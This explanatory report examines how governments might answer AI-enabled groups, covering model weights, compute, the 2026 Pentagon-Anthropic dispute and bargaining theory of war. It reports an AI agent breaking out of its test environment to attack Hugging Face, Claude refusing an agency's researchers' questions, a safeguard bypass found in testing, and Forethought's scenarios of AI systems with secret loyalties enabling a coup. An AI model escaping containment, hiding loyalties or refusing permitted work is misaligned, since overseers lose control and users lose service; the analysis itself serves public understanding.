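# Diplomacy or military force: how governments might respond to a powerful AI-enabled group

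## What is a powerful AI-enabled group, and what can a government do about one?

An AI-enabled group is a non-state organisation whose power to harm, coerce or resist a government comes largely from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It could be an AI company or a faction inside one, a criminal network, or an armed political movement. AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could pose much the same problem if they acted without anyone's orders. A government can talk to such a group, put legal and economic pressure on it, or use force. The choice depends on whether the state's position improves with time, whether anyone on the other side can make and keep a promise, what force would achieve, and how far the violence could spread.

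No government is known to have gone to war with a non-state group over the group's AI. Analysis of such a conflict has to rely on theories of bargaining in war, the history of states' dealings with armed and criminal groups, the 2026 disputes between governments and AI companies, and simulated crises. All of these are imperfect guides. Insurgents and drug cartels had territory and weapons, but their main asset was never something one member could copy and carry away. The companies in the 2026 disputes had no armed forces, and players in a simulation do not suffer the losses of a real war.

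### Weights, compute and host states

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the file and suitable chips can run the model. The top open models are about one terabyte in size, so a copy fits on a portable drive, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He adds that the owner of a dangerous model may be unable to prove to anyone else that every copy is gone.

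Many developers keep their models' weights private and serve the models over the internet, which lets them monitor how customers use them and block some of those customers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot withdraw it. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) think it is already obvious that bad actors will strip the safeguards from published models and retrain them on malicious data.

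Compute means the specialised chips and data centres needed to train AI or run it at scale. Training a model takes far more compute than running a single copy. On Barnett's figures, a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors to train, but then runs on a cluster of only a few. A government that controls the supply of chips can therefore stop a group from building such a model much more easily than from using a stolen or published one.

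A host state is any state where a group, its members or its computers are located. A group can have several host states, as when a gang's leaders live in one country and rent servers in another. The host state's police can make arrests that a foreign government cannot, and a foreign strike on the group is also a strike on the host state's territory. The host state sometimes has ties to the group. DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* that it is difficult to draw the line between Russia's criminal hackers and its government.

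### Four kinds of group

AI companies start with the most advantages. They control large data centres, train the strongest models, know best how to use them, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists these advantages and, although he runs the AI company Anthropic, ranks AI companies among the actors that might misuse AI to seize power, below the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic states with large data centres. A company also has an address, a bank account and lawyers, so a government knows whom to contact. A faction within a company is harder to deal with. If a chief executive and a few engineers have access that the board and the rest of the staff lack, officials could negotiate with the company in good faith without reaching the people who have that access.

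Criminal networks can rent or steal their AI. According to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026), the FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that malicious actors had been using a tool called ARTEX since at least August. ARTEX began as open-source software for testing network security, and it turns an operator's instructions into tasks for several AI agents. People with limited expertise can run it, and some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in less than three hours. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, the attackers took about 67,000 people's personal information. The original code disappeared from GitHub on 8 October, but copies and a commercial edition stayed in circulation. The tool depends on outside models, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and a company that serves a model online can close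 an account. Amazon linked ARTEX, with moderate confidence, to campaigns that sought credentials for commercial models and used stolen keys to pay for further searches.

For armed political movements, the more likely route is cheap drones and free software. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, argues that such movements often accept imprecise weapons and attack soft targets, so an open-weight model below a regular army's standards may be good enough for them. He expects such attacks within the next few years, a modest forecast because it requires no AI more advanced than what anyone can already download. Fishman once directed research at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center and now helps run a firm that sells safety services to AI companies, a commercial interest he discloses.

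When AI agents act without orders, there may be no group in the ordinary sense. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI and other firms later disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Each of those firms is a responsible party that a government can question and give orders to. But if agents copied themselves onto stolen or rented machines and no firm controlled them any longer, a government might have nobody to question.

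A government under attack may not know at first which of these it is dealing with. In late November 2026 a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the country's welfare payments. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the attack was AI-enabled, but the government named no culprit. Burnham did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or had carried out the attack itself, and his office said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*).

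### How AI could make a small group powerful

Until now, overpowering a state has required a great many people. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or expose the plan. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes how AI could remove that check. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them alone. They could build systems with secret loyalties, which pass security tests and later act for a hidden master. Or a few people could get exclusive access to AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

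Forethought worries about presidents and generals as well as company executives. For a private group, exclusive access looks like the most direct path, because the two kinds of loyalty are of little use for a coup until governments or armies have deployed the AI. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could run millions or billions of copies of a model, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. In one of its scenarios, a company automates its own research, replaces its employees and builds a huge base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break the company up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which disable key military and government officials. Building an army normally takes many people a long time, which makes it visible, but in this scenario nobody outside the executive suite needs to know about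 it.

A company might also gain power over a state without building weapons. If attackers use AI to find software flaws faster than people can repair them, defenders need AI as well, and the police and the army come to depend on whoever supplies it. If AI then takes over AI research, a lead of a few months could grow into a gap that no competitor can close, leaving the state with only one supplier able to protect it, including from that supplier's own models. The company could then dictate terms to the state. It could train its models to put its chief executive's orders above the military chain of command, or keep its best model in-house and use it to design weapons. All of this depends on how quickly AI-run research produces better AI. The leading developers have recently stayed within months of one another, and a government with several comparable suppliers is much harder to coerce.

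### Reasons for doubt

In April 2025, Forethought itself held that AI would have to become far more capable before it notably raised the risk of a coup. AI-assisted hacking has advanced since then, though sources disagree about how far. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes a report in which Anthropic says that AI has erased the skill gap between lone criminals and state-sponsored spies. The report's cases include an espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a software-exploit workshop run by Chinese undergraduates. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), it found that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and had gained no abilities that ordinary attackers lack.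 The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. The British account is probably the better guide to the typical case, because it covers attacks across several sectors, whereas Anthropic was describing operations it had picked out and disrupted. Neither account addresses whether a company could run factories and robots without people, which the drone scenario requires.

A private group also needs things it cannot easily supply for itself. Amodei says that AI companies mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or at least very suspicious. He also calls chips and the tools for making them the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. Barnett notes that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end chips. Data centres need land, permits, guards and a great deal of electricity. Most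 of this comes from governments or from firms that governments regulate. Staff can resign or inform on the group. The companies also remain financially small compared with states. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours notes in *Extreme power concentration* that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. For an AI company, those means include courts, regulators, competitors and its own employees.

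A group's dependence on the state helps a government only if the government uses it. Private firms make many of the most consequential decisions about frontier AI, including how quickly to build it and when to release it, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026). Washington has shown that it can restrict access to chips through export controls. In January 2025, the Biden administration extended controls to the weights of certain advanced models, but the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it.

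Chips constrain some groups far more than others. The scenarios in which a group defies a state assume millions of copies of a model, which need large data centres in known places under some government's jurisdiction. A gang or an armed movement with a stolen model and a few processors is much harder to find, but it can do much less. So at present the groups with the most AI power are mostly the easiest to locate. That may not last, because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, according to estimates Barnett cites. A model that takes 10,000 processors to train today would take about 370 in three years at the slowest of these rates, or about 170 in one year at the fastest.

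### The range of responses

A government's options run roughly in order of violence:

- Private contact. An official telephones a chief executive, or an intermediary carries a message to a gang. This costs little and commits nobody.
- Formal negotiation, in which both sides put terms on the table and someone has the authority to accept them.
- Legal orders and sanctions. A court or regulator can order a company to halt a training run, hand over a model or split itself up. A finance ministry can freeze a group's accounts and forbid others to sell it chips or computing time.
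- Arrests, which require named suspects and either a police force within reach of them or a host state willing to help.
- Cyber operations against the group's computers, to spy on them, disrupt them or wipe them.
- Limited strikes: a raid or a bombing against one target, such as a data centre, after which the government stops and waits.
- Sustained military action to destroy the group or to seize its people and machines.

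A government need not try these options in order, and their value depends on the group. Police with a warrant can enter a domestic company's data centre and switch it off, which achieves most of what bombing it would, but a warrant would have little effect on an armed movement abroad. Zelikow and colleagues recommended in 2024 that governments prepare a playbook of options for when AI systems begin to improve themselves. They warned that officials would need continuing access to the most advanced models to judge when extraordinary measures were called for.

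The United States widened the cyber option in 2026. A presidential memorandum of 12 August, summarised in Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability*, lets vetted private companies enter foreign networks under federal authorisation and oversight. They may gather intelligence on transnational criminal groups and disrupt or destroy the groups' systems and data. Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reports warnings about escalation and about attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack and who, if anyone, ordered it. If the attacker misjudges either, an operation against a gang can hit a foreign government.

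Talks and force compete because each can undermine the other. Opening talks gives a group warning and time. If the group's main asset is a file it can copy, a few hours may be enough to put that asset beyond the reach of any strike. A strike may kill or scatter the only people who could have agreed to terms and made the rest of the group comply. The survivors also learn that contact with the government is dangerous.

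Governments combine diplomacy and force, often through coercive diplomacy, which is negotiation backed by the threat or limited use of force. A company that would ignore a request may hand over its model weights if the alternative is a police raid. The threat works only if the company's executives believe that the police will raid it if they refuse and will not if they comply.

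## What have governments done so far with groups that hold powerful AI?

In February 2026 the United States put this kind of pressure on Anthropic, which was then one of its military suppliers. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), gave the company three days to accept his terms for using its AI. The company refused and the government punished it, but did not use police or soldiers. The public record is unusually full because the lawsuits that followed brought both sides' emails into court.

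### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The usage policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets with no human involved. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

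In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a wider deployment, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January Hegseth instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract, which must have left Michael little room to compromise.

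In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each of Anthropic's refusals. He wrote that today's AI is too unreliable to run weapons without a human, and that the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work together on the problem. On surveillance, he argued that the law has not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

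The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the demand a common-sense request that would stop Anthropic from jeopardising critical operations, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Hegseth told the company that his other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was mainly over who decides how the model is used, which a promise about the Pentagon's own plans could not settle.

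On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a firm from defence contracts because its products might expose the buyer to spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to comply. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. He pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated Claude as essential to it. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

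On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. Yet the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months and continued to negotiate. In the days after the announcement, it told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March.

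### What the Defense Production Act could have compelled

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, allows the president to direct private industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes the law's routine power from its drastic one. The routine power lets the government put its order ahead of other customers' orders for a product that a company already sells. The drastic power lets it force a company to accept a contract and lets it allocate goods and services on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. The government has barely used the allocation power since the 1950s, so its limits are largely untested.

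Much would have depended on exactly what Hegseth demanded. If he wanted the same model without the contractual limits, the government could say it was only changing the terms of sale. Anthropic could answer that Claude without those limits is a product it doesn't sell to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording helps the government here. An order to retrain Claude to remove its built-in restraints would look much more like a demand for a new product. It might also violate the First Amendment, if courts treat training choices as expression. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, later filed a brief on Anthropic's side, but he wrote this analysis before the deadline and concedes several points to the Pentagon.

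He also observed that Hegseth did not have to win in court, because a credible threat might be enough to change the company's behaviour. The threat failed, and the government then carried out its other one, the supply-chain label. This was the less useful of the two if the aim was to get Claude on better terms. An order under the Defense Production Act might have given the Pentagon the model without restrictions. The label could hurt Anthropic and warn other suppliers, but it obliged the Pentagon to give up a model whose capabilities Hegseth had called "exquisite".

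### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March. One, Section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" will do so, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

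On 27 August the California court struck down the designation under Section 3252. The government's whole rationale was set out in a four-page memorandum, and by then its lawyers had abandoned the central claim, that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The only remaining reason was that the Pentagon did not trust a company that criticised it in the press. The court found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had not given the company the chance to respond beforehand that the Constitution requires. It accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

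On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk even without bad intent. It relied on two incidents, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026): Claude had refused to answer questions from an agency's researchers, and Anthropic had claimed that a possible Pentagon operation would violate the terms of use. The Pentagon feared that such a refusal during a live operation could lead to deaths. The majority also saw no causal link between Anthropic's public criticism and the designation, which it attributed to the failed contract talks. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent under both laws.

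The Pentagon's strongest point is that Claude might refuse a task in the middle of an operation. That risk would justify buying from another supplier, but it is harder to see how it justifies the original ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. The evidence of refusals is also weaker than it first appears. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer that is critical of the ruling, notes that Anthropic later resolved the cases in which Claude had refused tasks. In the case that the California court describes, a health agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version built for national security work.

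Both rulings stand for now, so a permanent injunction blocks the designation under Section 3252, but the Pentagon can still use the other law to keep Anthropic out of its contracts. Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) reported in September that the Pentagon was fast-tracking its move to other models. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed the request, warning that the ruling threatens every defence contractor (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The government opposed the rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Rehearings are rare, but Morse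 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks this one is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The order of 12 June

While that case was pending, the Commerce Department also moved against Anthropic. In a letter the company received at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, the department ordered it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two newest and most powerful models. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic cannot reliably tell its users' nationalities, so the only sure way to obey was to switch the models off for everyone, which it did within hours. Sources told Axios that the company had 90 minutes to comply (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*).

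The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it was most likely the Export Administration Regulations. These rules cover technology as well as physical goods, and treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls against access to an AI model before.

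How well the rules fit depends on what the department meant to control. They most clearly cover model weights, which are the technology itself. But customers who use a model online never receive its weights, so a ban on exporting them would have affected only the company's foreign staff. Some outputs, such as instructions that enable a cyberattack, arguably count as controlled technology too. Using a model remotely is much less clearly an export at all. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, presumably because its members thought existing law did not cover it.

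The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could be used to make a cyber weapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused. Anthropic said that the tester had found a narrow flaw which exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government already knew of these, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same ones.

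If Anthropic's account is right, banning only its models would have protected very little, because an attacker could have used a competitor's. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company from the Pentagon, which makes the order harder to see as a purely technical precaution. The flaw may still have been dangerous, but outsiders had little basis for judging whether the order was proportionate, because the technical evidence was disputed and there was no published standard to measure it against.

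The timing was also odd, because Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models only ten days earlier. The order provided for voluntary testing run by the National Security Agency, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all welcomed it. Amodei had gone further in an essay that month, arguing that the government should have the power to block a model if independent tests show unacceptable risks. So the company accepted a government veto in principle, provided it came with safeguards against arbitrary decisions.

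The models were still offline when Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, and both sides were signalling that they wanted a quick settlement. The California court noted that by late August officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos in a range of sensitive settings. This suggests that the two sides had returned to bargaining, but it is unclear whether Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards or the government had relaxed its demand. The order succeeded in turning the models off, but the first days cannot show whether it won the government any lasting concession.

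### Negotiated steps

On 29 September, four days after Anthropic's defeat in the D.C. Circuit, its leaders signed a White House accord with Trump. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed as well. Each company promised four layers of oversight, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do during training and use, and that keep them from hacking into outside systems
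- a team inside the company that checks whether those controls work
- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is voluntary and does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its message to the companies as an instruction to press ahead and police themselves. The accord does say that turning these steps into law may make sense later.

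When the administration's AI task force met the accord's signatories on 3 December, the companies agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the external auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold a first board review by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they may find it much harder to judge the quality of the audit, particularly if the company chooses and pays the auditor.

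OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon suggests that a deal on the original dispute was possible. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in July that its defence contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The first two closely resemble the limits over which Anthropic lost its place. This is OpenAI's own description, and much depends on the exact wording and who interprets it. Still, it supports the view that the Pentagon objected less to the limits than to a supplier that insisted on them in public and might enforce them in its own way.

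Anthropic has since adopted a restraint that no government required. Amodei announced on 30 November that each new model would spend an extra six weeks on alignment with human values before moving to large-scale training, according to *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026), a Romanian report that draws on the news agency AFP. The company will review the policy in January and may extend it. It has also moved more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards. Six weeks is a significant delay with competitors so close behind, but Anthropic can reverse the decision at any time.

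Governments have continued to use compulsion alongside these agreements. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over how it tests its models. The company called the suit unfair.

### Criminal users

Criminal groups have no government contracts to lose and little reason to obey official letters, so governments have relied on ordinary law enforcement against them. In May 2024 Tokyo police arrested a man who had used chatbots to write ransomware, and he later received a suspended prison sentence. That December the US Treasury sanctioned a Moscow organisation, which it linked to Russian military intelligence, for using AI to mass-produce disinformation about the American election. In early 2025 a US court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website belonging to a network that used stolen credentials to resell access to the company's AI services.

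Each of these measures required a suspect within reach, a named organisation, or a website under a cooperative court's authority. ARTEX, the hacking tool in the FBI's November warning, is harder to act against because copies of it are still circulating. In such cases, AI companies can do part of the state's work by closing the accounts an attacker depends on. In his February statement, Amodei said Anthropic had shut down cyberattacks by Chinese state-sponsored groups that tried to misuse Claude. Hegseth called Anthropic a security risk, but a government that shuts down such a company loses this help.

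None of these cases involved soldiers, and no government is known to have gone to war with a group over its AI. Trump's August 2026 memorandum is closer to military force than an arrest or an account closure, because it lets vetted companies destroy a criminal group's systems and data abroad. It does not involve sending troops or aircraft.

### The argument over private power

In disputes like the Pentagon's with Anthropic, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, and the economics blogger Noah Smith hold that a state cannot tolerate a private rival in the use of force. Their argument rests on a definition, usually credited to the sociologist Max Weber, of the state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate violence in its territory. If AI becomes a decisive weapon, a company that alone decides who may use it has taken over part of that monopoly.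 The government would then eventually have to bring the company under control, however reasonable its executives were.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, objects to coercing a private firm. The court docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists him among the signatories of a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. He objects on principle, but also because a firm that expects punishment for refusing a contract term has good reason to avoid government work altogether, which leaves the state without the technology it wanted.

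The two positions differ on whether Anthropic was exercising force or only declining to sell on certain terms. The record favours the second reading, because Anthropic could not stop the Pentagon from breaking the restrictions except by going to court or ending the contract, and it had offered to help the Pentagon leave. Thompson and Smith's argument is stronger when applied to the future, when a company might keep its best model for itself and the state might have no comparable supplier. In February 2026, Hegseth could still boast of having many other suppliers to choose from.

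Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a narrower case for the Pentagon that does not depend on predictions about superweapons. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, he grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that a supplier creates uncertainty when missions depend on it and it reserves control over lawful uses. That is a sound reason to choose a different supplier, but it is too broad to justify penalising the old one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a logistics firm would also count as a supply chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection.

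Someone could fully accept Thompson and Smith's premise without supporting what Hegseth did. Their argument supports public control over dangerous capabilities, which Congress could provide through a licensing law that applies to every developer. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants a government agency with enough technical skill to examine the companies closely. She told Axios that regular assessments, perhaps quarterly, should cover each company's most capable models, including unreleased ones. Assessing unreleased models makes sense if the worry is that a company could rival the state's force, because a company planning to challenge the state would have no reason to release its best model first.

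### What legal pressure can show about force

These disputes offer some evidence about coercion. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during negotiation, then refused to give up the last two under an explicit threat. It told the court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. So a severe economic threat can fail against a company with a great deal to lose, if yielding would conflict with what its leaders see as its purpose. Anthropic could also expect a judge to hear its case, and within six months one had ruled in its favour. An armed movement or a gang that defies a government has no such protection, which might make it more willing to settle early, or more inclined to fight because it sees no safe way to lose.

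In June, by contrast, the company obeyed within hours. It only had to switch something off, which it could easily reverse if the dispute ended well. The law behind the demand also looked plausible enough that defiance would have been dangerous. A government that wants quick compliance should probably make similar demands, though one company's behaviour in two disputes is weak evidence for a general rule.

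The Pentagon depended on Claude and needed months to remove it from its systems. A military strike on the supplier would have cut off the service overnight, so a state that depends on a group's AI has to replace it before it can safely use force. American officials were also inconsistent. They called Anthropic a risk while seeking a contract with it, and later discussed new work with it while defending the designation in court. A threat is much less effective if its target cannot tell whether giving in would end the pressure.

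The record so far contains almost nothing about the use of force. Anthropic has known offices, publicly identified executives and a business that depends on the law, and it never tried to hide its weights, move its computers abroad or turn its models against the government. It obeyed in June at least as much because of those circumstances as because of the government's power. If a group had already copied its weights to machines in another country, the same letter would have had no practical effect except to warn the group that the government was coming.

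## Why might the two sides fight instead of settling, and whom does delay favour?

Even the winner of a war loses lives and resources. If both sides can roughly foresee how a war would end, they could agree on a similar result in advance and avoid those losses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what stops them. He was writing about states, but most of his reasoning also applies to a government facing an AI-enabled group.

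### The settlement range

Suppose a government and a group are in dispute over a stake worth 1, such as control of a powerful AI model. If they fight, the government has a 0.8 chance of winning the whole stake. Fighting causes losses of 0.1 for the government and 0.15 for the group, in the same units. The numbers here and in the examples below are illustrative.

War is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.70 to the government and 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 to the group. The government therefore prefers a deal to war if it gets more than 0.70. The group prefers a deal if it gets more than 0.05, which leaves the government less than 0.95. Any deal that gives the government between 0.70 and 0.95 is therefore better than war for both sides. This is the settlement range, which Fearon calls the bargaining range.

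The range is 0.25 wide, the sum of the two sides' losses from fighting. A more destructive war therefore leaves more room for a deal. Even a government that is very likely to win can do better by settling, since it could get 0.85 from a deal and only 0.70 from a war.

Fearon measures the losses from fighting relative to the value of the stake. If officials believe that a group's AI threatens the survival of the state, losses that would normally deter them look small by comparison, and the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war narrows. Some of these settlements remain as long as fighting causes losses, so the size of the threat cannot by itself explain a war. Fearon gives three possible explanations: each side knows things that the other doesn't, one side cannot be trusted to keep a deal, or the stake cannot be divided.

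### Hidden information

Suppose the group has secretly found flaws in the military's networks and puts its chance of winning at 0.5. It will now refuse any deal that leaves it less than 0.35, so the government can get at most 0.65. The government doesn't know about the flaws and still insists on at least 0.70, so no deal is acceptable to both sides.

They could fix this by telling each other what they know, but both have reasons to lie. A weak group wants to look strong to get better terms, and a strong one may hide its strength to keep the advantage of surprise. Fearon proved that, in a simple version of this bargaining, statements that carry no penalty for the side making them do not change the risk of war. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The Germans had already predicted "some blustering"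 from St Petersburg, and the warning had little effect on them.

Sometimes a side can't prove its strength without giving up a military advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan might have won concessions by convincing the Russians that they were overconfident, but explaining how it planned to fight would have helped Russia prepare.

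AI capability is especially easy to hide and hard to prove. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. A government may know how many chips a company owns without knowing what the company's best unreleased model can do with them. If a group reveals a flaw in the power grid to prove that it can break in, engineers can repair the flaw. The government may also be weaker than it thinks, because a hidden cyberattack could have compromised its systems before the confrontation began.

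The two sides could also see the same test results and disagree about what those results mean for a war. Fearon would attribute this to the limits of human judgement, because neither side is hiding anything from the other. Sharing more data might not help, but an evaluator both sides trusted might.

Actions are more convincing than statements when a weak group could not take them or would not risk it. A group could briefly shut down a port to show that it can, but that is an attack, and the government might respond with force. Fearon warns that signals strong enough to be believed can raise the risk of war. A company can show its capabilities much more safely by letting government testers examine its models.

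Uncertainty can also lead a government to risk war knowingly. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the group is weak and a 30% chance that it is strong. A weak group would have a 20% chance of winning a war, and a strong one 50%. Either type would accept a demand for just under 0.65 of what is at stake, but only a weak group would accept a demand for just under 0.95. A strong group would reject the larger demand and fight, but that demand is still worth more to the government on average, at about 0.785 compared with just under 0.65. So a government that cares only about the average result makes the larger demand and accepts a 30% risk of war.

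Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, doubts that hidden information explains long wars. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength and determination, yet many civil wars continue. He also points out that learning more about an opponent can make war more likely. Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. In most models based on hidden information, a government with complete information would always prefer to make enough concessions to avoid war, which poorly describes Britain's choice.

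### Commitment problems

A commitment problem exists when a deal would suit both sides but one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. It is most serious where nobody can enforce the deal. Courts can normally enforce deals between a company and its own government, as Anthropic showed when it sued the Pentagon. That protection disappears if the group is beyond the courts' reach or strong enough to ignore them, or if the government stops obeying its judges.

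An AI-enabled group would find it very hard to make some promises believable. It could promise to delete a dangerous model but might be unable to prove that it had. If it promised not to use the model for hacking, the government would struggle to check without constant access to the group's computers.

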